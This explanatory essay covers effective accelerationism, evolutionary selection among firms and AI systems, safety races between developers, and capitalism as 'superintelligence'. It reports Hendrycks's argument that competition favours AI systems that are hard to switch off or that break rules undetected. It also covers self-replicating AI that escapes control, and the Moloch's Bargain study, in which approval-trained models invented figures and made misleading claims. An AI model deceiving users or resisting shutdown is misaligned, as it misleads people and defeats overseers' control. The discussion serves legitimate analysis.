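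Other firms are a large part of a firm's environment. A shop that opens late wins customers until its rivals open late too. Late opening may be good for shoppers, but the shops end up with the same customers and higher wage bills. If customers' total spending is fixed, the firms' sales must have an average growth factor of 1, regardless of selection.

Selection also reduces the variance it depends on. In the industry shown in the table, firms with a growth factor of 1.2 account for about 97% of output after 20 years, and the mean growth factor is then rising by only 0.001 a year. Progress can continue only if someone keeps introducing new kinds of firm. Verdon and bayeslord could reply that this is why a society must protect the freedom to experiment, and they would be partly right.

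Grafen's more detailed model helps to show how far the reply goes. In it, the ideal value of some trait, such as the thickness of an animal's fur, drifts steadily as the climate changes. Mutations help the population to keep up with the ideal, but they also produce more individuals far from it. Once the population settles down, these two costs reduce its growth by

μ/2τ + λ²/2μ²

Here a larger μ means more variation, λ is the speed at which the ideal moves, and τ is how well individuals tolerate a poor fit. The term μ/2τ is the loss from producing misfits, and λ²/2μ² is the loss from lagging behind the ideal. If the ideal does not move (λ = 0), the best amount of variation is zero. If it starts to move eight times as fast, the value of μ that minimizes the total loss is four times as large. The model supports the view that a fast-changing society needs a lot of variety, but it also shows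 that there can be too much. Fisher's theorem does not determine how much is too much for an economy.

Fitness is also different from welfare. The firms with a growth factor of 1.2 might be bakeries that make the best bread in town, or they might be lenders that hide their fees. The formula gives the same result in both cases. To conclude that selection among firms makes people better off, one has to show separately that firms grow by serving people well. Andreessen tries to show this by arguing that both sides gain from a free exchange, but his argument works less well for the lenders than for the bakeries.

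Finally, selection can favour a dangerous method until it causes a disaster. Suppose careless firms grow by 20% a year and careful ones by 10%, but the careless method carries a 1% chance each year of a disaster that destroys the industry and its customers. If each kind starts with half the market, the careless firms will have 85% of it after 20 years without a disaster. Over 50 years, the chance of a disaster is about 40%. The disaster would ruin the careful firms too, because they would have no customers left. Verdon's willingness to accept more downside for more upside does not account for this kind of loss.

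### Creative destruction

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter described capitalism as a process of creative destruction, in which new products, methods and firms ruin old ones. He argued that department stores and mail-order companies are more important competition for a shopkeeper than the similar shop across the road, and that they may put both shops out of business.

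Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that markets meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but they do not regard technology as a typical case. Engineers can predict some of the effects of a change before they make it. They improved aircraft by trial and error and also by understanding aerodynamics. Firms copy features from unrelated rivals, whereas most animals inherit only from their parents. So an economy combines design with selection, since designers produce most of the variety and customers choose among their designs.

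Undirected variation can be useful when a problem has too many possible solutions for anyone to reason through. Since the 1960s, programmers have used genetic algorithms, which randomly vary a set of candidate solutions and keep the best. Boudry accepts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that these methods often beat deliberate design on such problems. But they rely on a programmer to decide what counts as a good solution, and nobody makes that decision in a market.

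Schumpeter also thought that innovation depends on profits above the competitive level. A firm that expects rivals to copy its invention immediately has little reason to pay for research, so the hope of a temporary monopoly keeps firms innovating. Andreessen wrote that markets prevent monopolies, but Schumpeter thought they prevent only permanent ones, and only as long as newcomers can enter.

### Whether the market does the right amount of research

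In 1992 the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt turned Schumpeter's idea into a mathematical model in *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*. They shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for this theory, and the economic historian Joel Mokyr received the other half for his work on the conditions that allow technological progress to continue.

In the simplest version of the model, people either make goods or do research. Innovations arrive at random, more often when more people do research. Each one raises productivity by a fixed proportion and gives its inventor a monopoly until the next innovation comes along. The value of an innovation to its inventor is

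V = π ÷ (r + p)

where π is the yearly profit, r is the interest rate and p is the yearly rate at which new innovations arrive. Suppose an invention earns 10 million a year and the interest rate is 5%. If nothing could ever replace it, it would be worth 200 million. If p is 15%, it is worth only 50 million. The prospect of a lot of research in the future therefore discourages research today.

Aghion and Howitt found that an unregulated market can do either more or less research than would be best for society. Inventors cannot charge customers the full value of what they invent, and later inventors build on their ideas without paying, so the market tends to do too little. But part of an inventor's profit is taken from rivals, which economists call business stealing, and this pushes the market toward doing too much.

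For example, suppose an old drug earns its maker 100 and a new drug would earn 150 but leave the old one with no sales. A rival company would spend up to 150 to develop the new drug, although total profits would rise by only 50. If the research costs 120, the rival gains 30, but society loses 70 unless the benefits to patients and later inventors exceed that. Business stealing also tends to make innovations too small, since a modest improvement may win a firm the whole market.

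The theory that best explains how markets generate growth thus gives no general reason to think that they generate the right amount. Which effect is stronger has to be measured. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen measured both effects using data on American firms from the 1980s and 1990s. Because two firms can use similar technology without selling similar products, the economists could estimate separately how much a firm gains when others with similar technology do research and how much it loses when its direct competitors do. They found that the gains were much larger, and put the return to society on research spending at about 55%, compared with about 21% for the firm that paid for it.

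In 2019 Brian Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen extended the data to 2015 and found a wider gap, with a social return of about 60% and a private return of about 15%. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers instead compared the growth of the whole economy with its spending on innovation. They found that even on cautious assumptions, the benefits are several times the cost.

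On these estimates, effective accelerationists are right that slowing research in general would be expensive. But the estimates also imply that the market on its own does too little research, which is an argument for public funding or tax credits. If inventors keep only 2% of the value they create, a figure Andreessen likes to cite, they will leave many worthwhile projects undone.

The estimates are also averages across many kinds of research, and they measure benefits mainly through sales and output. A more addictive cigarette could raise the estimates, and the risk of a disaster that has not yet happened would not lower them. So we cannot infer from them whether the next large AI model will bring a return like that of the average research project.

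### Selection among AI systems

Selection can also support the opposite of Verdon's conclusion. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition will favour AI systems with traits that harm people, even if nobody wants those traits. He, too, cites Fisher's theorem, as one reason to expect many different AI systems rather than a single dominant one.

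His argument starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

- **Variation:** individuals differ. Companies already adapt AI systems to different tasks and give them different goals.
- **Retention:** each generation resembles the one before. Developers reuse code, data and training methods, and they copy successful rivals.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread more than others. Businesses adopt some AI systems widely and abandon others.

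None of this requires genes or reproduction, and it is hard to dispute. The controversial step is about which traits will spread. Hendrycks imagines one AI system that is easy to switch off and another so involved in a company's daily work that switching it off would be very inconvenient. The company is more likely to keep the second, whether or not anyone intended it to be hard to remove. Similarly, a business whose AI system is told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one whose system must never break it, and may outgrow its more honest competitors. Evolution could also be very fast, since developers can change software in minutes.

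Hendrycks doubts that AI systems would evolve to help people the way animals sometimes evolve to help each other. Animals help partners who can repay them, and people may have little to offer a much more capable machine. Animals also help relatives, but AI systems would be more closely related to each other than to people.

Hendrycks calls the harmful traits selfish, but he uses the word very broadly and does not require the systems to have selfish motives. An AI system that takes over someone's job may count as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also counts a system that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors. Competition will very likely favour traits like these, but the claim that it will also favour deception or a desire for power would need separate evidence.

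The argument directly challenges the e/acc founders, who expected selection to favour conscious, intelligent minds and trusted the result. Hendrycks thinks people who welcome AI replacing humans are confusing evolution with progress. Evolution also produced parasites and lions that kill other males' cubs. If AI systems can suffer, an unending arms race could be as bad for them as for us. He adds that even someone who cares only about filling the universe with intelligence should not hurry. Each year of delay would put at most a few galaxies out of reach, which is a very small loss compared with the risk of ruining the whole future by rushing.

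### Breeding and running wild

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but reject Hendrycks's conclusion. They point out that farm animals and dogs meet them too. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce, and over many generations they have made most breeds gentle and obedient. The result of selection depends on who is selecting and what they want. Blind natural selection makes animals selfish, but developers still decide which AI systems to build, copy and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich agree that the danger would be grave if AI systems started to reproduce without human control, which they call going feral.

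This reply shows that competition between AI systems need not favour selfishness, but not that the systems will be safe. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred dogs to fight, and that an army might select AI systems for their ability to kill. Breeders also can select only for traits they notice. Hendrycks observes that people who try to train an AI system by rewarding true answers in fact reward answers they believe to be true. A system that flatters its users may therefore do better than an honest one, although its developers and users say they want honesty.

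In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without them. They think AI may soon move from the first to the second. In passages that Boudry quotes, they argue that domestication is a poor comparison because farmers select for things like milk and wool, which don't make an animal harder to control, while AI developers select for intelligence, which may make AI harder to control. They add that users can freely copy and modify open models, and that a platform may prefer whatever keeps people's attention, even if the original developer selected for obedience.

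Boudry answers that thousands of separate owners bred dogs too, and that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce a single dangerous type. He adds that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. The point about breeders is reasonable as long as each owner bears most of the harm their animals do. The chess comparison is weak because a chess program only chooses moves on a board, while companies are building AI systems to act for them in the world.

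His explanation of why AI systems are now so docile is also a problem for e/acc. He credits pressure from companies, consumers and regulators, but Verdon wanted to remove the pressure from regulators and told companies to "stop neutering your models". In the same conversation, Amjad welcomed a leak of an AI model's numerical weights, which let anyone copy and change the model, and wanted more leaks like it. An effective accelerationist can still use the domestication argument, but only by showing that companies and customers would select against dangerous traits on their own.

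If AI systems escaped human control, attempts to remove them could select for systems that are harder to remove, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. According to a release from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, Müller and colleagues therefore want AI reproduction to stay under complete central control. Boudry expects something more like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has caused plenty of damage but no catastrophe. Even so, he thinks governments should probably ban AI agents that copy themselves in the wild.

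## The case that competition destroys what people value

Hendrycks's warning about AI systems is a special case of an older argument about competition in general. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) argued that competition can make people give up things they all value, even though none of them wants this to happen. He took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, who used the name of an ancient god associated with child sacrifice for everything monstrous in modern civilization. Many readers take Ginsberg's Moloch to be capitalism. Alexander thought capitalism was a big part of it but not all of it.

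### Competition without a culprit

Alexander asked who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it. He imagined a country where custom requires people to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and to help kill anyone who refuses or objects. Every citizen wants the custom to end, but nobody dares to stop first, so it survives without a tyrant.

His more realistic example is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the waste from all of them wipes out their profits. A filter costs $300 a month to run, and if all the farms use one, each earns $700. But an owner who switches his filter off earns $999, while the others earn $699. Others copy him, and once 400 owners have switched off their filters, those owners earn only $600 each, less than when everyone filtered. None of them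 gains by switching the filter back on, because that would cost $300 and save $1. A voluntary pact fails for the same reason, since an owner earns the most by being the only one who ignores it.

When people compete on one measure, someone generally does better on it by sacrificing something else, and the others have to follow or fall behind. For example, a newspaper that stops checking its stories with a second source can publish ten minutes before its rivals. Once all the papers stop checking, none is ahead and readers get less accurate news.

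If competition always worked like this, it would have left very little worth having. Alexander thought four things had limited it so far. When resources are plentiful, people can do things that don't help them compete. Some cruelties reduce output, so even a slave owner who cares only about output has to let his workers eat and sleep. Businesses have to please customers and politicians have to please voters, so their success depends on what people want. And people can coordinate, mainly through governments, to forbid sacrificing what they value for a competitive advantage.

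He feared that technology would weaken these limits. A machine doesn't need sleep, and a company that is very good at persuasion can please its customers without serving them well. The effect on coordination is the hardest to predict, because technology helps both governments and the people who evade them.

### The same process, valued in opposite ways

Alexander and the founders of e/acc describe much the same process, in which competition reshapes the world without anyone directing it and eliminates whatever does not help in the competition. Alexander was reading Land when he wrote his essay. Verdon expects the things that survive to be those useful to civilization, while Alexander expects them to be those useful for winning. The same things can serve both purposes for a long time. Andreessen relies almost entirely on the need to please customers to keep it that way, but Alexander saw that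 need as only one of several limits on competition and thought it was weakening.

An effective accelerationist can answer that the process has a good record, having produced minds, art and modern medicine. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable, this gives no strong reason to think the good trend will continue. He worried that competition might eventually favour systems without consciousness, an outcome Verdon and bayeslord thought evolution would prevent.

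The economist Robin Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that Alexander has no empirical or theoretical proof that competition will make our descendants give up everything they value. Hanson is right, because the fish farm example shows only that such a trap can exist, not that the whole economy is one. Whether a particular industry is in a trap depends on the payoffs to the people in it.

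### Two developers and a safety test

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each decide whether to test a new model for dangers before launch. Testing takes time, so a developer that skips it gets to market first. The table gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A skips | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. If B skips, A gets 2 by skipping and 1 by testing. B faces the same payoffs, so each does better by skipping, whatever the other does. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both skip and get 2, although each would get 3 if both tested.

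Repetition can change the result. Suppose that after each launch there is a probability p of another one, and that each developer tests until the other skips, then skips in every later round. A developer that always tests can expect 3 ÷ (1 − p) in total. One that skips immediately gets 4 now and 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + 2p ÷ (1 − p). Testing is at least as good if p is ½ or more. With p at 0.8, for example, testing yields 15 and skipping yields 12. But this works only if each developer can find out what the other did and later rounds matter. If one launch could put a company permanently ahead, the threat of retaliation would not deter it from skipping.

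Liability works even in a single round. If skipping the test adds more than 1 to the damages a developer expects to pay, testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. If it adds 1.5, a developer that skips alone gets 2.5 instead of the 3 it would get by testing, and two that skip get 0.5 each. Both would then test, so each would get 3 and pay no damages. Self-interested developers should therefore welcome such a law if it also covers their rivals.

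A binding agreement has the same effect if it comes with a penalty. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the fine has to be more than 2 for the expected fine to be more than 1. A third developer who has not signed brings the problem back, because the two signatories now have to worry about losing to that developer.

In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on his blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish. Ricón suggests that 95% selfishness would be enough to change the outcome. If this means giving other people's gains 5% of the weight of one's own, it is not enough here. A would have to value B's payoff half as much as its own before testing became the better choice, and a fish farmer would have to give his neighbours' losses a weight of about 30%. But a little concern can matter a lot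 when many people are at risk. If skipping the test causes the public an expected harm of 30, a developer who gives that harm a weight of 5% counts it as 1.5 and runs the test.

The payoffs are also open to dispute. If customers distrust untested models, a developer that skips testing alone might get only 2.5. A developer that expects its rival to test would then do best to test too, and the problem would be whether developers trust each other to test rather than the temptation to skip it. So the argument depends heavily on whether a developer gains by being the only one to skip testing. The table also leaves out the public, who may suffer from an unsafe launch or benefit from an early one.

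### A race with a single winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the case in which repetition cannot help. It assumes that the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its speed is its skill minus s, and the fastest team wins. The winner's s is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

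A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, all n teams choose the same level of safety:

s = μ ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

If everyone knows everyone's skill, the best team wins and chooses

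s = Δ ÷ e, again up to 1

where Δ is its lead over the second-best team. If the leader took more care than this, the second team would do better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. The average chance of avoiding disaster, with both μ and e equal to 1, is then as follows:

| Number of teams | No team knows any team's skill | Every team knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
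| 5 | 20% | 17% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous in both columns, and so does knowing more about them. Teams cut their precautions to almost nothing when they know the race is close, and with many teams it usually is. Less enmity makes the race much safer. If e falls to 0.5, two teams always avoid disaster when they know nothing, and avoid it 58% of the time when they know everything. The race is also safer if skill matters more than risk-taking, which a larger μ represents.

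More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but an extra team can make it slightly safer if each team knows only its own skill and hardly minds losing. The best of three teams is likely to be more skilled than the better of two, and a more skilled team can take more care and still win.

The model conflicts with one conclusion that follows from Hayek, that there is a reason to want many independent developers. The dangerous information in the model is about the teams' skill, so the model is not a general argument for secrecy. In the model, the teams cannot inspect each other's precautions or promise to keep to them, and an agreement on safety would need information about those precautions.

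The model's conclusion depends on its assumption of a single decisive winner. If AI instead advances through many products and many smaller accidents, a careless company can lose customers or end up in court before it does anything irreversible, and the model overstates the danger. The model also does not estimate how likely a decisive lead is.

### Language models that compete for approval

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a Stanford University paper, tested whether competition makes language models less honest. It used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The instructions for each task told them to stay faithful to the source.

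For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions of a text. A second language model played twenty customers, voters or users, who each commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the first model in two ways. One method taught it to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. The other, which they called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. The trained model then competed against the original on 1,024 new items per task, and a third language model checked the texts for harmful content.

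The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's share of the audience's choices exceeded 50%, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misleading claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misleading claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Invented figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
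| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Invented figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Invented figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Invented figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Harm increased in nine out of ten combinations of model and task, counting both training methods and every type of harm, including populist language and encouragement of dangerous behaviour.

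The count that produced those nine had two exceptions, both Llama results on social media. The paper's summary makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain increased deception by only 5.7%. The 14% rise is also small in absolute terms, about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. The largest effect, the near-tripling of invented figures in Qwen's social media posts, does come from the same run as the 7.5-point gain.

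A more serious problem is that deception sometimes increased without any competitive benefit. When Qwen learned to imitate the preferred sales pitches, misleading claims rose by 57%, but its success with customers hardly changed. Perhaps any further training on its own texts would have made the model less careful. El and Zou did not train a comparison model on texts chosen at random, which would have helped separate the effect of competition from that of training.

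The measures of harm are also crude. The test for disinformation covered only numbers that were not in the source, so it would flag a true figure and miss any lie that didn't include a number. When El and Zou replaced the audience's life stories with profiles of age, sex, education and income, misleading claims and populist language still increased. Invented figures in campaign speeches did not increase on average, and encouragement of dangerous behaviour fell slightly.

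El and Zou showed pairs of sales texts to 38 people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. This is very close to the result with simulated customers, so the gain in persuasiveness probably carries over to real people, at least for sales. But the participants never received the product. A real buyer who discovers that the case is not silicone can return it, write a bad review and avoid the seller in future. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may punish made-up claims in ways that their simulated users could not.

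The experiment suggests that training a model to win approval can make it less truthful even if its instructions demand the truth. This is most worrying where the audience cannot check the claims, as with a campaign speech the day before an election. The experiment does not show how honest AI systems would be in a market with repeat customers and laws against fraud. Companies can also refuse to take part. OpenAI's systems rejected an attempt to train one of its models on the election task, though they did not reject training on the other two tasks.

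### Competition that raises quality

Unlike the race over filters, most market competition benefits customers. When two bakeries compete by making better bread, the losing bakery is worse off but everyone who eats bread gains. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the former poker player Liv Boeree described Moloch as the god of "unhealthy competition or negative sum games", in which the players' total losses exceed their gains. Her example was an arms race, where each country spends more on weapons and none becomes safer. Effective accelerationists can accept that such games exist and still hold that markets are usually positive-sum.

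English hospitals provide evidence for both sides. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts with health authorities. The authorities could bargain over prices and could see waiting times, but not death rates. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found in *Competition and Quality* (2008) that hospitals with more rivals shortened their waiting times, but more of their heart-attack patients died. From 2006, patients could choose their hospital and the government fixed the price of each treatment. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper found in *Death by Market Power* (2013) that death rates fell more where hospitals had more competition.

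Competition thus made hospitals worse when they could win contracts by neglecting what buyers could not see, and better once the rules stopped them from competing on price. If AI is similar, competition should make models faster, cheaper and more helpful, since users notice these things at once. It is less likely to protect people who don't use a model from someone who uses it to help attack a power grid.

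### The fear of a world controller

Alexander did not think that better rules for particular markets would be enough in the long run, because a society that gave up some competitive advantage to protect its values might lose to one that did not. He hoped for a "Gardener", a superintelligent AI that would care about human values and be powerful enough to end the competition for good. Many effective accelerationists consider such an AI more dangerous than the competition.

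In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, bayeslord traced e/acc partly to Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from simple materials. He suggested that some future invention might be like this, and that civilization could then survive only with much stronger policing and global governance. Bayeslord summarized the recommendation as a "global panopticon with predictive policing and a world government". After the pandemic, he found it alarmingly plausible that governments and wealthy people worried about AI would build something like it. Andreessen compared a few intellectuals planning humanity's future to communism, which he said had led to hell on earth every time.

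Bayeslord's summary, which he admitted was a loose paraphrase, leaves out an important condition. Bostrom argued that safety might require surveillance and world government if such an invention is likely, and he did not claim that they were desirable all things considered. But the fear is reasonable. Competitors can replace a bad company, and a country that falls behind its neighbours can change course, but nothing outside a world government could correct it if it turned cruel or made a mistake.

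Bayeslord's alternative was to spread AI as widely as possible. If a few organizations keep powerful models to themselves, he argued, the rest of society stays unprepared, and anyone who builds a similar system for bad purposes gains a huge advantage. If everyone has access, people can adapt their defences as the technology improves. This argument is good when defenders can use the same tools as attackers, as when a bank uses AI to find and fix security flaws in its own software. It fails for Bostrom's easy bomb, because having a bomb does not protect a city from other people's bombs.

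An authority far smaller than a world government could also restrain most races. The fish farmers need a rule for one lake, and the two developers need a law in the country where they both do business. Bayeslord's objection is weak against such rules but much stronger when the competitors are states, because no authority stands above them. States have sometimes managed with treaties and inspections, though these offer less certainty than a controller would. Someone who believes that even a small failure rate would be fatal will find treaties inadequate, and is pushed towards the panopticon bayeslord feared.

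### Land's answer

Land does not deny that competition strips away what people care about, but he thinks nobody should try to prevent it. In his blog post *Hell-Baked* (2015), he argued that merciless selection produced everything of value in the living world, including human intelligence. On this view, Alexander wants to protect the products of selection by shutting down the process that made them. A Gardener that kept human values fixed would end the growth of intelligence, which Land cares about more than human happiness.

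His premise about the past has a good deal of truth, but it does not support his conclusion. People can value what selection produced without valuing whatever it produces next, just as someone who learned courage in a war can hope there will never be another. Selection produced affection between parents and children because affection helped children survive. If machines can compete better without it, the same process will remove it. Land would accept that. He and Alexander disagree about what is worth keeping, so no fact about competition could prove him wrong. Andreessen cannot give Land's answer, because he promised the machine would serve people.

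## The claim that capitalism is already an unaligned superintelligence

Land and Alexander agree that competition moves in a direction none of its participants chose. Several writers have gone further and compared capitalism, or the corporations in it, to a superintelligence, AI researchers' term for a system that greatly outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking. Robert Miles, who makes videos about the dangers of AI, sets out the usual reasoning in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*. It holds that corporations are "a kind of misaligned superintelligence" because they outperform individuals at many mental tasks and pursue profit, which differs from humanity's goals. He notes that people who accept this comparison draw very different conclusions, mostly along political lines.

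### Who has made the comparison

Land treats capitalism and AI as one process. Land wrote that the circuit between commerce and industry shows "ever greater autonomy, or automation" as it tightens. On this view, capital turns into AI as it depends less and less on people. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Amjad summarized Land's view as "Capitalism is artificial intelligence production". Andreessen said in the same conversation that people have been building AI "the hard way" for 300 years, which makes the company an early and clumsy kind of AI. Verdon predicted that companies and AI would merge. He expected companies to train models on their private data until a whole company became a superintelligence, in which each employee resembled a model that had learned part of the data.

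In December 2017 two science fiction writers used the comparison to criticize capitalism. The British novelist Charles Stross (2017) told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that corporations are "very old, very slow AIs". He dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, when Britain created a register where anyone could set up a company for a fee. He compared them to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which ends up turning all the metal in the solar system into them. A company's stated goal may be to brew beer or sell life insurance, but every company also has to bring in money, which Stross thought was as vital to it as breathing is to a mammal.

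Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, started with a similar example from Elon Musk, a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilization to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang thought this AI behaved just like a technology start-up pursuing a monopoly. Both lack what psychologists call insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. The people who run a corporation presumably have this ability, he wrote, but capitalism does not reward them for using it.

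The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi made the comparison in the other direction, likening language models to older institutions such as markets. *Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023) discusses a popular cartoon that shows a chatbot as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from the horror stories of H. P. Lovecraft. *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023), the longer version of their argument, describes markets, bureaucracies and even democracies as older monsters of the same kind. They also condense more human knowledge than any one mind could hold, and they can also frighten the people they harm. The economist Brad DeLong has since called these institutions "slow-AI" systems, in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025). Farrell does not go as far as Stross or Land. He wrote of markets, bureaucracies and language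 models that "None are actually intelligent, or capable of making choices on their own behalf."

### How intelligent a market or a company is

Calling capitalism an unaligned superintelligence involves three claims: it processes more information than any person could, it pursues a target, and that target differs from what people want. Farrell accepts the first but denies that markets choose anything, so each claim needs a separate argument.

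The claim about information is the easiest to defend, because it is mostly Hayek's point about prices. But prices and other market signals work by leaving things out, and people can exploit what is missing. Farrell and Shalizi's later paper, *AI as Social Technology*, gives an example from the historian William Cronon. In nineteenth-century Chicago, dealers sorted grain into a few broad grades, which made a national market possible because distant buyers could order grain without looking at it. The owners of the grain stores profited at the farmers' expense by buying their crops, mixing just enough good grain into the poor grain to reach a better grade, and selling the mixture at the higher price.

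Processing a lot of information is not enough to make something superintelligent, since a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three kinds:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything that a human mind can do, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** combines many smaller minds so well that the whole greatly outperforms any thinking system that exists today.
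- **Quality superintelligence** thinks better than people do, in roughly the way that people think better than chimpanzees.

Corporations most closely resemble collective superintelligence, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*. But Bostrom reserved the term "superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any present group of people, so no existing company qualifies.

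*Corporations vs. superintelligences* is an article on Arbital, a reference site whose articles on AI came mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence. It argues that corporations fall short of superintelligence because they are superhuman only at tasks that many people can work on side by side. At other tasks they do about as well as a capable person, and sometimes worse. For example, 10,000 accountants can check 10,000 tax returns in the time one accountant needs for one, but 10,000 people cannot prove a theorem 10,000 times as fast as one mathematician, because each step of the proof depends on the steps before it. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong players. Kasparov won, although the crowd played far better than most of its members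 could have alone.

Adding people to work on a problem helps less and less. Suppose, for example, that the quality of their ideas follows a bell curve. The best of 100 ideas will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) better than a typical idea, and the best of a million will be about 4.9 better. Having 10,000 times as many ideas therefore less than doubles the lead of the best one, and someone still has to recognize that idea among the other 999,999.

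A reader of the AISafety.info article objected that clever organization might do more than this, because many ordinary minds working together could imitate a greater one. The objection has some merit. Nobody knows every step needed to make a modern computer chip, yet thousands of companies make chips together. Over a century, a market economy solves problems that no individual could, and in that sense it may deserve to be called a collective superintelligence. But nobody can give it a problem and expect an answer within days. Yudkowsky and others fear a system that could apply all its ability to one problem, such as how to stop its owners from switching it off, and a market economy has never done anything like that.

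### Whether it has a target

Companies usually pursue more than one target. Stross listed a company's stated purpose, profit, expansion into new areas, and the wishes of whoever is in charge at the time. Government agencies are similar. *AI as Social Technology* cites Herbert Simon's study of an American public works agency of the 1930s that had to revive the economy and also help the unemployed immediately. Both aims were reasonable, but officials had no formula for how much of one to give up for the other, so they had to make a political decision.

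It is harder to say what target an economy as a whole might have. An optimization process does not need a mind, so an economy could move steadily towards an outcome without anyone intending it. Companies each seek profit, but competition among them reduces their combined profit, so total profit may not be the economy's target, even though it is the obvious candidate.

Suppose a loaf of bread costs 20 pence to make, and a town buys 100 loaves a day if bread is free and one fewer for every penny on the price. A single bakery would make the most profit by charging 60 pence. It would sell 40 loaves and make 1,600 pence. If many bakeries compete, the price falls to about 20 pence, and they sell 80 loaves and make almost no profit. The customers' gain, which is the total difference between what each loaf is worth to its buyer and what the buyer pays for it, rises from 800 pence to 3,200. An economy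 that maximized profit would merge all the bakeries, but competition raises the total gain of buyers and sellers from 2,400 pence to 3,200.

This supports Andreessen's view, because the gain goes to people. It also shows that the target depends on the rules. If the law lets the bakeries merge or agree on prices, the town is back at 60 pence. Anyone who claims that capitalism pursues profit, growth or human benefit therefore has to specify which kind of capitalism they mean. Land avoids this difficulty only because he includes growth in his definition of capital, and we learn little about actual markets from that definition.

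Even under good rules, the measure that competition raises differs from what people want, because it counts wants in money. A rich man may pay £500 for a baldness treatment, while a poor family can pay only £5 for a malaria drug. Companies will then put more research into baldness, although hardly anyone would say that it matters more than malaria. Harms that have no price add to the difference. It is therefore fair to call markets "unaligned" in the sense that their target differs from human wishes in some respects, but the word is misleading if it suggests that the two usually conflict, since people want most of what they buy each day.

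### The comparison feature by feature

Comparing capitalism to a superintelligence helps us understand AI only to the extent that the two share the features that make a superintelligence dangerous. Companies and market economies have some of these features only weakly.

| Feature | Large company | Market economy | Advanced AI, as people who fear it imagine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks or years for a major decision | Seconds for some prices, years for a new factory | Much faster than human thought |
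| Unity of purpose | Partial | Very little | Possibly complete, even across many copies |
| Planning | Years ahead | None as a whole | Years ahead, and around human resistance |
| Improving its own design | New tools and management | Stronger companies replace weaker ones | Redesigns itself and copies the best version |
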